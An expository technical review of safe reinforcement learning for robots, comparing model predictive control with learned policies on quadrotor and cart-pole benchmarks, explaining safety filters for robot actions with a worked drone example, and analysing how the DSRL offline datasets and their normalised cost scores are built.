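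PPO and SAC could not use the prior model. A researcher could build a second simulator from the same wrong equations, train PPO in it for as long as needed, and count only the later experience in the PyBullet simulator as data. PPO would then start with a policy suited to roughly the right robot. This comparison would separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of the learning method.

MPC may also have an advantage in tracking. The environment returns the entire reference path at reset, so a planner can account for upcoming turns, while the learner's observation includes only the current target. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, found that such preview reduced MPC's tracking error in their own quadrotor simulation and, on a figure-eight, eliminated every handover to a backup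 controller.

The size of the systems also matters. The 2D quadrotor has six state variables, while the body of a real quadrotor has twelve. None of the tasks involves walking, grasping or pushing, where contact with the ground or an object makes the equations harder to plan with. Reinforcement learning might do better relative to control theory in Gronauer's Ant environments, but neither suite tests this.

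### MPC against tuned learners

Yuan and colleagues considered thorough tuning out of scope, although they noticed that a larger batch size made PPO more stable, especially in quadrotor tracking. Tuning can change the ranking even among classical controllers. Dao and colleagues compared four of these at fixed settings, then again after trying twelve candidate settings for each. Sliding-mode control, which pushes the system towards a chosen surface in its state space, moved from last place to first. The ranking stayed the same with 48 candidates, but sliding-mode control's first place depended on a wider search range for one of its settings.

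In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) tuned MPC, PPO and SAC with the same automated search tool and trained each learner with five seeds. Their tasks include a cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor from safe-control-gym, though they wrote their own implementations. The table gives each controller's cost (lower is better), with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

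| What the MPC's model leaves out | MPC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: random noise in velocity | 101.4 | 131.6 ± 34.1 | 103.5 ± 0.4 |
| Cart-pole: random noise in all four state variables | 88.0 | 251.3 ± 92.1 | 93.3 ± 2.7 |
| Cart-pole: friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2D quadrotor: extra lift near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 ± 0.34 | diverged |

MPC won everywhere except on the uneven track, where all five SAC runs beat it. To explain the pattern, Schulte and colleagues estimate how much perfect information about whatever the model omits could improve a controller. They compare the ordinary MPC with an "oracle" MPC that is given every disturbance in advance, and average the relative reduction in cost.

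For the quadrotor, the reduction is only 4%. The extra lift is up to 8.6% of gravity at the tested heights, but MPC replans at every step and corrects for it without knowing its cause. For the cart-pole with noise in all four variables, the oracle cuts the cost by 88%, but a learner can't predict random noise. The force from the uneven track has a large effect and is predictable because it depends on the cart's position and velocity, so SAC could adapt to it through training.

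SAC beat a non-learning MPC by only about 8%. Schulte and colleagues didn't test GP-MPC, which is meant to correct predictable errors that depend on the state. Their results support choosing reinforcement learning over MPC with a fixed, wrong model in some cases, but they don't settle whether it beats a controller that starts with that model and improves it. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO failed on the one task where SAC won, and SAC failed on the quadrotor.

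Schulte and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Koryakovskiy and colleagues that found a similar pattern on a cart with a pendulum. Nonlinear MPC was better if the researchers could identify the true parameters, but reinforcement learning was better once the model error passed a break-even point.

### Time to compute

A simulator normally pauses until the controller has chosen an action, but a real drone keeps moving. Simulation therefore favours MPC, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, over a trained policy network, which needs only a quick calculation.

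Dao and colleagues recorded how long their MPC took to compute each command, then repeated the simulated flights with the commands delayed by those times. Three of four MPC configurations failed with the delays measured on a desktop computer, and all four failed with those measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations eliminated every missed deadline in these timing profiles. A comparison that reports only tracking error would not reveal this timing problem. Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC at a lower frequency, which suggests that computing time was already a concern in their much smaller tasks.

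### From flat simulations to real drones

Since the paper, *safe-control-gym* has added a quadrotor that flies a figure-eight in three dimensions and support for acados (a faster solver for MPC), and has moved from Gym to Gymnasium, according to its current documentation. The software index Ecosyste.ms also lists DDPG, another model-free learner, among the controllers.

The group used an extended version of the suite to run a drone competition at a robotics conference in 2022. Each team wrote a controller in simulation to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, through a series of gates. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes four simulated levels, which added uncertainty about the drone's mass and the positions of gates and obstacles, and a fifth round in which the organisers ran the same code on real drones in Toronto. To check the simulator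 beforehand, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each. Real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 cm on average.

None of the three leading teams flew a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The winners, H², joined waypoints with polynomial curves and replanned when the drone got close enough to see a gate's exact position. Ekuflie came second with a form of MPC. The team from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) came third with a planned path and a small neural network that estimated errors in the drone's assumed mass. The format may have discouraged end-to-end learning, because an existing controller on the drone stabilised it and teams only sent that controller targets to follow.

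The scoring also affected the ranking. In each round, the organisers awarded up to 20 points for safety and speed and up to 20 for efficiency, meaning little flight and learning time. H² earned 100 of its 150 points from efficiency, with the full 20 in each of the five rounds. On safety and speed alone, Ekuflie would have come first with 65 points, USTC second with 60 and H² third with 50. In the hardware round, however, H² had the best safety-and-speed score and Ekuflie came last of the three. Ekuflie's team thought the most likely cause was delays, including the MPC's computing time, that kept their controller from running at its intended rate. The organisers set no hard limit on computing time and noted that controllers needing a lot of computation did well in simulation but transferred worse to hardware.

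*Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning and control theory more directly, on a real drone. It presents a drone simulator whose developers include Angela Schoellig, senior author of *safe-control-gym*. Like safe-control-gym, the simulator provides symbolic models in CasADi, but it runs on a graphics processor and peaks at about 900 million simulation steps per second across many parallel copies, compared with about 9,300 for the single safe-control-gym quadrotor in the laptop test. Schuck and colleagues trained policies in Crazyflow and flew them on a real Crazyflie along a looping path, five times at each of two speeds. PPO's average tracking error was 15.9 mm at the slower speed and 14.7 mm at the faster one, while nonlinear MPC's was 14.2 mm and 19.0 mm. A policy trained with gradients calculated through the simulator's equations had lower errors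 than both, at 8.7 mm and 11.8 mm.

PPO needed 1.61 seconds of computing time to learn the slow path and 17.58 seconds to learn the fast one. It would still be data-inefficient by the measure in *safe-control-gym*, since those seconds contain a vast amount of simulated flight, but none of that experience came from the real drone. The real data was used beforehand to fit the physics model. This takes under four minutes of flight for the simpler kind of model that the MPC used, while the more detailed model used to train the policies took extensive measurements to build. Both approaches thus used prior knowledge of the drone, PPO through its simulator and MPC through its planning equations. When both have an accurate model, the tenfold gap in data has little practical importance.

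These flights took place in open space, with no constraints for the two methods to satisfy. Learning under constraints has proved harder. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) used both safe-control-gym and a real Crazyflie, and tested two established model-free safe-learning methods, one of them CPO. Neither method converged on the drone tasks.

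## Safety filters and how safe-control-gym tests them

A safety filter sits between a policy and the robot. If a proposed action would take the robot out of a safe set, the filter replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't. The safe set contains states from which some allowed sequence of actions keeps every constraint satisfied. *Safe Learning in Robotics* writes the filter as an optimisation:

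$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,u) + w \in \Omega \ \text{ for every } w \in D$$

Here u_prop is the proposed action, U is the set of allowed inputs and Ω is the safe set. The prior model f predicts the next state, w is its error, and D is the set of errors the designer thinks possible. The filter doesn't use reward, so it can protect any policy, including one trained without regard for safety.

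### A drone under a ceiling

The suite's 1D quadrotor, whose height z obeys z̈ = T/m − g under a thrust T, makes a good worked example. Suppose there is a ceiling at 2 m. "Every height below 2 m" is not a valid safe set, because a drone can be below the ceiling and moving too fast to stop. The rotors only push upwards, so the hardest way to brake a climb is to cut the thrust and let gravity do the work. From an upward speed v, the drone still rises by v²/(2g). It can stay below the ceiling if

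$$h = 2 - z - \frac{v^2}{2g} \ge 0$$

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of this kind, non-negative on the safe set, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h$$

where a is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, h is large and may drop quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not drop at all. For the climbing drone,

$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{g}\left(\frac{T}{m} - g\right) = -\frac{vT}{mg}$$

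and the condition becomes

$$\frac{T}{mg} \le \frac{a\,h}{v}$$

The left side is thrust as a multiple of what the drone needs to hover. In this example, a is 2 per second and the policy always commands twice the hover thrust. At a height of 1 m and a speed of 1 m/s, h is 0.95 and the filter limits thrust to 1.90 times hover thrust, so it barely changes the command. At 1.5 m and 3 m/s, h is 0.04 and the limit is 0.03 times hover thrust, so the filter nearly shuts off the motors.

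At a height of 1.5 m and an upward speed of 3.5 m/s, h is −0.12. The drone is still half a metre below the ceiling and has broken no constraint, but it will reach 2.12 m even with the motors off. No filter can keep it below the ceiling from there, so the filter has to intervene earlier, while the drone is still in a safe state.

Finding h was easy here because braking distance has a simple formula. Robots with more moving parts rarely have such a simple formula, so some researchers try to learn barrier functions from logged data. Once users have a barrier function, they can compute its rate of change from the suite's symbolic equations of motion. If those equations are inaccurate, a neural network can learn the error in the computed rate from data.

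### Planning an escape, or checking one step

Model predictive safety certification (MPSC) filters actions without needing a formula for the whole safe set. At each step, it searches for a sequence of inputs that satisfies every constraint over a short horizon and ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Of the sequences that qualify, it picks one whose first input is closest to the proposed action. This is the same method as model predictive control, but with a different objective. To allow for model error, the usual version tightens the constraints by a margin that covers the worst error in D.

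For the drone, the terminal set might be the states in which it hovers safely below the ceiling. Stopping from 3 m/s takes 0.31 seconds, or 16 steps at 50 decisions per second, so with a shorter horizon MPSC would reject that speed even if the drone had plenty of room above it. MPSC needs a model, a bound on the model's error, a terminal set with its controller, and enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

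The learned safety layer needs only a way to measure the constraints, not the equations of motion. Before the policy starts training, a neural network learns from experience how each action changes the value of each constraint at the next step. The layer then finds the action closest to the policy's for which all the predicted values stay within their limits.

The safety layer's weakness is that it checks only one step ahead. At 50 decisions per second, a drone at 1.5 m and 3 m/s climbs about 6 cm before the next decision. A layer that checks only height would allow the policy's command for double thrust and intervene only when the ceiling was a few centimetres away. An engineer could fix this by using h as the constraint, but that requires knowledge of braking, which the layer was supposed to do without. *Safe Learning in Robotics* therefore classes safety layers among methods that encourage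 safety. CBF filters and MPSC can guarantee safety, either always or with a chosen probability, if their assumptions hold.

### Violations in the suite's own tests

On the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues measured how the fraction of time controllers spent violating a constraint changed as their training data increased. They compared a filter with a learned CBF, PPO with a safety layer, plain PPO, and GP-MPC, which handles constraints in its own planning.

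The CBF filter and GP-MPC started from the same inaccurate prior model. Both needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations. After training, all three had similar violation rates. Plain PPO also improved but did not match GP-MPC or the CBF filter.

The prior model probably explains the difference in data, as it does GP-MPC's head start in performance. The layer's good final result is more surprising, because the layer looks only one step ahead. But plain PPO also became safer with training, so the policy may have learned to avoid some states where the layer acts too late.

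In a second test, the 2D quadrotor had to follow a path that extended beyond its constraints, so a controller had to give up some tracking accuracy to stay safe. GP-MPC did this and met the constraints. PPO with a safety layer had fewer violations than a linear MPC with the wrong parameters, but it struggled to balance tracking against safety and didn't fully satisfy the constraints.

This is probably the more informative test, because the task pushes the controller towards a violation. But neither test isolates the value of a filter, because the CBF filter had a prior model and the safety layer didn't. The comparison also left out MPSC, although the group had implemented it for PPO. The score is a fraction of time, which is weaker than the per-step constraint.

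### Training with the filter on

A policy trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that would violate a constraint, which the filter then keeps correcting. This causes chattering, a jerky motion that wastes effort and worsens tracking. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied three remedies. They filtered actions during training, penalized each correction in proportion to its squared size, and started episodes only from states that the filter could certify as safe.

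The safety filters were tested in safe-control-gym on a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor with twelve state variables. A PPO controller had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, within position limits 5% smaller than the figure. A filter based on model predictive safety certification (MPSC) predicted 20 steps ahead. The maximum return was 250, and each result is an average over five training runs, tested from 100 starting states.

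| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| PPO, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three remedies, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three remedies, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

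The clearest benefit is the drop in training violations. The gain in return over the best ordinary method is 2%, which is small next to a standard deviation of about 14. Penalising violations in the usual way achieves much of the improvement over plain PPO.

The filter reduced the number of training steps needed but made each step slower to compute. Filtering with safe starts reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many steps as ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 in 40% as many. With all the remedies, each step took about five times as long to compute, so in wall-clock time the filtered learner was ahead early on but took longer to pass 200. On a real robot, fewer steps would matter more.

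With a correction penalty of 1, the return falls from 214 to 31 when the filter is removed, because the policy had come to depend on it. A penalty of 10 preserves the average return, but every policy in the study violated constraints without the filter.

For the hardware test, the researchers trained policies in a simulation that included the drone's own software, randomised physics and added noise. They then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie. Ordinary PPO scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, PPO with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7 and the best filtered version scored 316.1. Filtering was less effective in this noisier training simulation, where the filtered versions violated constraints on 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, depending on the correction penalty. Those rates are far below ordinary PPO's 47.7%, but they would be a concern if the training took place on a real drone.

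Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to remove the filter after training. Their target was a humanoid robot, whose noisy sensors and limited computing power make a runtime filter awkward. They combined a CBF filter during training with a reward term that penalises unsafe proposals. They didn't use safe-control-gym. Their controlled comparison was a two-dimensional navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts:

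| Training method | Success with runtime filter | Success without runtime filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without a runtime filter, almost all of the improvement comes from the reward term. Adding the filter to training raises success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The filter seems to help more when the dynamics are uncertain. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, training with both the filter and the reward term led to success in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone. The filter also prevented accidents during training. Yang and colleagues then used both to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 cm high without a runtime filter. However, a policy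 that runs without the filter loses the filter's guarantee, even if it has learned to behave safely.

### What a guarantee depends on

A filter's guarantee is a conditional statement, and the drone under the ceiling shows how each condition can fail.

First, the safe set has to be valid for the robot's actual motors. Suppose the designer had assumed that the drone could brake at 2g, and had therefore used h = 2 − z − v²/(4g). At the boundary, the CBF condition would require a thrust of −mg. The rotors can only push upwards, so the optimisation would have no solution.

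The model's error also has to stay within the assumed bound, and some errors matter more than others. If the filter overestimates the drone's mass by 50%, it permits 50% too much thrust, which has the same effect as raising a from 2 to 3. The drone brakes later, but the limit still reaches zero at the boundary and the safe set remains valid. An updraft that supports a tenth of the drone's weight is more dangerous because it weakens the braking. From 1.5 m and 3 m/s, a state that the filter counts as safe, the drone would rise to 2.01 m even with its motors off.

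Bounding the error on a real robot is difficult. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports a largest measured error of 0.1267 for its Crazyflie flights, but it treats many of the large values as outliers and sets the bound at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. This is a sensible engineering choice, but the proof assumes that no error exceeds the bound, and some of the measured errors did.

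The CBF condition also assumes continuous control, but a computer holds each command until the next update. When the drone is at a height of 1.95 m and climbing at 0.05 m/s, the condition allows up to 1.99 times hover thrust. A filter that updates 50 times a second would lower the limit to 0.36 times hover thrust at the next step, keeping the drone safe. At ten updates a second, the drone would pass the ceiling before the next command, climbing at about 1 m/s.

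Yang and colleagues derive a bound on this effect for a robot whose velocity the policy sets directly:

$$h_k \ge (1 - a\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{a\,\Delta t}$$

Here Δt is the time step, k counts steps, and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term shrinks to zero as Δt does, but for any finite step it can leave h slightly negative, so a careful designer adds a margin.

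Finally, the optimisation must have a solution, and the computer must find it in time. MPSC's theory guarantees that a solution exists if the model error is bounded and the terminal set is suitable, because the backup plan from one step still works at the next. In practice, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the state constraints, letting the filter break them for a large penalty when it had no other solution. They attribute the remaining 0.22% of violations in simulated training to this. The filtered policies had no violations in the final simulated tests, but soft constraints don't provide the hard guarantee of the original formulation.

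### Learning the filter without a model

Reinforcement learning can be used to learn the filter itself, without relying on the system's equations. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this while preserving the structure of a predictive filter. For a linear system, such a filter solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The numbers in those constraints normally come from the system's equations. Yin and colleagues instead used PPO to learn the numbers, with rewards for avoiding violations and for leaving the proposed action unchanged.

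They tested the filter on their own versions of a cart-pole, a double integrator (a mass that the controller pushes along a line) and a system of four water tanks, rather than in safe-control-gym. A conventional controller with random noise of increasing average size supplied the proposed actions. The learned filter had no violations in any reported test. On the cart-pole, it needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for a model-based predictive filter.

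The model-based filter did badly under heavy noise. In one cart-pole tracking test, it raised violations from 23% of steps to 68%, and with still more noise its solver found no solution. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon, but the solver also failed on the double integrator, where the linear model is exact. A predictive filter with an exact model and a proper terminal set should remain solvable after a safe start, so the baseline's setup probably didn't meet those conditions. The result shows that a filter can increase violations, but it is weak evidence against well-configured predictive filters.

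A user can train the "model-free" filter without a model but can't certify it without one. The paper's test, which can certify a trained filter as safe for every proposed action, uses the matrices of a linear model, so it doesn't cover the nonlinear cart-pole on which the filter performed well. The test also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic programme exactly, whereas the trained network typically stops after about ten iterations.

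### Relying on a backup manoeuvre

Another way to avoid computing the full safe set is to choose one backup manoeuvre and check that it would still work. For the drone, this could be cutting the thrust until it stops climbing and then hovering. A gentler backup would make the filter intervene earlier. If the backup only reduces thrust to half the hover value, the drone brakes at g/2 and needs 0.92 m to stop from 3 m/s, so the filter would have to intervene at a height of 1.08 m rather than 1.54 m.

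Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three designs:

- Backup CBF counts a state as safe if the backup would succeed when started immediately, and uses a CBF condition to keep the robot in such states.
- Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup. If the simulation ends badly, the backup takes over.
- gatekeeper simulates longer runs of the policy before the switch, and lets the policy continue if any of these runs ends safely.

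Model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper with only one switching time. Kim and colleagues prove that if gatekeeper's search includes that time, gatekeeper lets the policy act wherever shielding does.

The difference was large in a simulated corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. The backup was to drive into the pocket. With Backup CBF or shielding, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot sheltered from the first pass and then drove to the goal, which also counted as a safe place to end. The policy kept control for 87.5% of steps with gatekeeper, 55.3% with shielding and 28.8% with Backup CBF. Checking the possible switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's average computing time from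 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as shielding's.

The advantage depends on predicting the obstacle's motion correctly for up to 22 seconds, because in this task gatekeeper could simulate up to 10 seconds of the policy and 12 seconds of the backup. That is easy for a simulated obstacle with a fixed speed and much harder for a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues ran these tests in their own simulations, not in safe-control-gym.

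### Whether filtering costs performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good a policy can become, as many researchers had assumed it would. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set.

In this argument, the filter is part of the environment. The robot acts safely whatever the policy proposes, and the filter passes every safe action through unchanged. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any policy that never fails. An ordinary learning algorithm that would converge in an unfiltered environment of this type also converges in the filtered one, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

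The theorem's comparison is with the best safe policy, so a filter can still lower return relative to a policy that ignores the constraints. This happened in the figure-eight task, where unfiltered PPO scored higher by flying outside the limits. The theorem also covers only the end point of learning, not how fast it is reached. This may be why penalising corrections helped in *Safety Filtering While Training*, even though a perfect filter would make such a penalty unnecessary in the long run.

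The larger gap between theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes a perfect filter. The drone's CBF filter is not perfect, because at 1 m and 1 m/s it limits thrust to 1.90 times hover, although a brief burst of much higher thrust would be safe. Backup-based filters can be far more restrictive. In the corridor task, two of the three filters kept the robot from the policy's goal, although the goal was within reach.

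Oh and colleagues tested approximations to a perfect filter on two tasks with Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot, not on safe-control-gym. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. A filter that relied on the network's estimates allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or ordinary reinforcement learning. A second filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods.

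The simulated check works so well partly because a car can stop, and because the filter can test actions in a simulator of the same car. A drone has no equally simple safe state, and its real dynamics differ from the simulator's. Oh and colleagues had to approximate the safe set because their tasks have more than 40 observation dimensions, and exact methods don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables. The 2D quadrotor in safe-control-gym has six state variables, so a researcher could probably compute a nearly perfect filter for it, then measure how much return the CBF, MPSC and backup-based filters lose by being more cautious.

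## DSRL: how the logged datasets were made and how methods are scored

Offline learning lets a robot learn from recorded behaviour instead of trial and error, provided that enough has been recorded. D4RL supplied such recordings for ordinary reinforcement learning, but without safety constraints. In June 2023, Liu and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind released DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) to fill this gap, along with two companion packages. FSRL trains the agents that produced most of the data, and OSRL implements offline learning methods to test on it.

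### Old tasks, new source of learning

DSRL has 38 tasks, each with its own dataset.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Trajectories | What produced the data | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | Trained agents | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | 11,399 | Trained agents | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 15,384 | Trained agents | 10, 20, 40 |
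| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | A rule-based driver | 10, 20, 40 |

These counts add up to 76,093 trajectories. The counts in Liu and colleagues' overview add up to 75,207, which is 886 fewer. The BallCircle dataset has 886 trajectories, so they probably left it out by mistake. The datasets range from 651 trajectories for CarRun to 5,728 for AntCircle.

Most of DSRL's tasks come from the earlier suites, including the velocity, Run and Circle tasks and the 16 navigation tasks, which use the Point and Car robots in Goal, Button, Push and Circle. In DSRL, however, the learner never acts in the tasks during training. According to the project page, it has to produce a policy from arrays of observations, actions, rewards and costs, with markers for where each episode ended.

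The driving tasks come from *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a simulator built to test whether driving policies work on unfamiliar roads. It assembles each map by adding random blocks, such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, one at a time. It rejects any block that would cross an existing road and backtracks if too many attempts fail. The surrounding cars follow rules for keeping their distance, changing lanes and braking in emergencies, so they react to the learner's car. The learner observes 240 simulated laser distances, the state of its own car and the positions of the next checkpoints. It controls the steering, acceleration and brakes, and earns reward for progress and speed.

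DSRL's nine versions combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic. Li and colleagues had used a cost of 1 for each step in a collision and a cost limit of 1. DSRL's limits for driving are 10 to 40 times higher, but its costs also cover speeding and leaving the road.

### From training runs to a dataset

For the 29 robot tasks, Liu and colleagues first trained safe-learning algorithms online. FSRL has seven of these, including CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit while an agent trained, and they varied the algorithms and settings, so the agents' behaviour ranged from cautious to reckless. They also kept the randomness in each policy above a minimum, because an agent that had stopped exploring might not have adapted when the limit changed.

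They then pooled the trajectories and plotted each one as a point, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. Agents produce many similar trajectories, so some regions of this plot were very crowded. FSRL's code lays a grid over the plot and discards the excess trajectories from crowded regions. It does this during collection, to save memory, and again after pooling.

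For the driving tasks, they recorded a rule-based driver and varied its aggressiveness. No cost limit shaped these logs.

Thinning gives a learner examples of many trade-offs between reward and cost, but the number of trajectories at a given reward and cost no longer reflects how often any agent behaved that way. This matters for behaviour cloning, which copies common actions more than rare ones. If an agent had spent most of its training on one safe circuit, a policy cloned from the raw log would mostly repeat that circuit, whereas a policy cloned from the thinned log would learn from a mixture that no single agent produced.

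The filter also compares only total cost and total reward. Two trajectories with the same totals can come from different obstacle layouts, and discarding one of them loses information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded trajectories may not have been redundant, but they consider the remaining ones sufficient to solve the tasks.

### How the plot's shape sets the difficulty

Suppose the cost limit is 20. The best logged trajectories under that limit earn a reward of 300, and the best ones with a cost of 100 earn 600. An algorithm that maximizes reward will favor the trajectories over the limit, which Liu and colleagues call tempting. BC-Safe, which copies only the trajectories within the limit, avoids this problem but is unlikely to earn much more than 300. If only a few dozen trajectories are within the limit, BC-Safe may have too few examples to learn the task.

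A lower limit makes both problems worse, and the same limit can be much harder to meet on one dataset than on another. Costs in the CarCircle2 dataset go up to 400, so only the leftmost twentieth of the plot is within a limit of 20. In CarRun, no trajectory has a cost above 40, the loosest limit, so every logged trajectory is safe at that limit and BC-Safe trains on the same data as ordinary behaviour cloning.

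The highest reward generally rises with cost in the velocity and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, which are largely deterministic. The trend is much less clear in Goal, Button and Push because the layout changes randomly with each episode. Sometimes the robot starts with a clear path to the goal, and even a reckless agent earns a high reward at no cost. Its trajectory then appears in the best corner of the plot, next to those of agents that skilfully avoided obstacles. BC-Safe copies both kinds of trajectory, although the lucky one contains no example of how to get around a hazard. The trade-off between reward and cost still exists in these tasks and is visible in the training curves of the agents that generated the data, because those curves average over many episodes.

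Yao, Cen and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between imperfect demonstrations and the safe, rewarding behaviour the learner should produce. Their method, OASIS, changes the data rather than the learner. It uses a generative model to synthesise trajectories closer to the desired behaviour.

### Filters that make the data worse

DSRL includes three filters that researchers can apply to a dataset before training. The same settings always produce the same result, so different groups can test on identical data. The filters can also be combined, which gives hundreds of possible datasets.

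The density filter keeps only a chosen share of the trajectories, to simulate a shortage of data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most methods had lower costs when they trained on more data.

A second filter removes a rectangular region of the plot. Removing a band of costs tests whether a method can meet a limit for which it has few examples. The researchers also used this filter to build two kinds of biased dataset. The "tempting" dataset lacks the high-reward trajectories in the low-cost half of the plot, so it has no good examples of earning a high reward safely. The "low-reward" dataset lacks the high-reward trajectories in the high-cost half, which removes the incentive for risky behaviour. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, tempting datasets usually led to policies with high rewards and high costs, while low-reward datasets tended to make policies safer.

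Neither of these matches the log of a careful driver who never has an accident. The low-reward dataset still contains costly trajectories, just not the most rewarding ones, so a learner can find out which actions are dangerous. A researcher could use the same filter to remove every costly trajectory, which would match many real logs more closely.

The noise filter relabels a percentage of the high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward, to simulate reckless behaviour that went well by chance. Liu and colleagues tested it at 1%, 5% and 10%, and several methods lost a lot of reward while their costs rose.

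Even a small percentage can matter when safe data is scarce. If a log has 1,000 high-cost trajectories and 100 safe ones, relabelling 10% of the high-cost ones as safe adds 100 false examples, so half of the trajectories BC-Safe copies would be unsafe. The filter is a fairly crude model of bad data, however, because it changes the totals for whole episodes, whereas a faulty collision sensor would be more likely to miss particular events.

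### Normalised reward and cost

To score a policy π, DSRL's protocol runs it in the simulator and adds up the reward R_π and cost C_π of each episode, without discounting later steps. It then scales both:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}$$

Here κ is the cost limit, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. None of the standard limits is zero, so in practice the normalised cost is the same as Gronauer's, with the same pass mark of 1.

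The reference rewards stay the same when a filter changes the dataset, so a researcher can compare scores before and after filtering. But r_max doesn't depend on the cost limit and may come from a trajectory that exceeded it. Like Gronauer's scores, then, these scores don't show how close a policy is to the best safe one. A policy's reward can also fall outside the range of the reference rewards, and Liu and colleagues report scores from −1.01 to 1.05.

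DSRL tests each method at three cost limits, with three random seeds per limit and 20 episodes per seed, and averages the results over all 180 episodes. Most methods need retraining for each new limit, so each of them requires nine policies per task and 342 for the whole suite. The Constrained Decision Transformer is an exception because it takes the desired limit as an input. All the experiments together took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours.

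Testing at several limits is better than testing at one, because a method might happen to do well at a single limit. But as in Gronauer's suite, the same limit is stricter in a longer episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the limits allow violations on 2% to 8% of steps in Goal and on 10% to 40% in BallRun.

### How averaging can hide a broken limit

Normalising before averaging also creates a problem. Suppose one policy costs 30 per episode whatever limit it is given, while another uses each limit exactly:

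| Cost limit | Fixed policy's cost | Normalised | Adaptive policy's cost | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 40 | 1 |
| 80 | 30 | 0.375 | 80 | 1 |
| Mean | | 0.875 | | 1 |

The fixed policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. It also gets a better safety score than the adaptive policy, which meets all three limits.

For any policy with a fixed cost C, the mean is

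$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40} + \frac{C}{80}\right) = \frac{7C}{240}$$

This mean stays below 1 until C reaches about 34. It equals 0.58 when C is 20, the strictest limit, so a method that ignores the limit and has a mean between 0.58 and 1 passes even though it breaks the strictest limit. The same range applies to the tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 40.

Ordinary behaviour cloning, which copies the whole log without using the limit, is one example of this. Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.95 for it on PointGoal1 and mark it as safe. That works out to an average cost of about 33, well over the strictest limit of 20.

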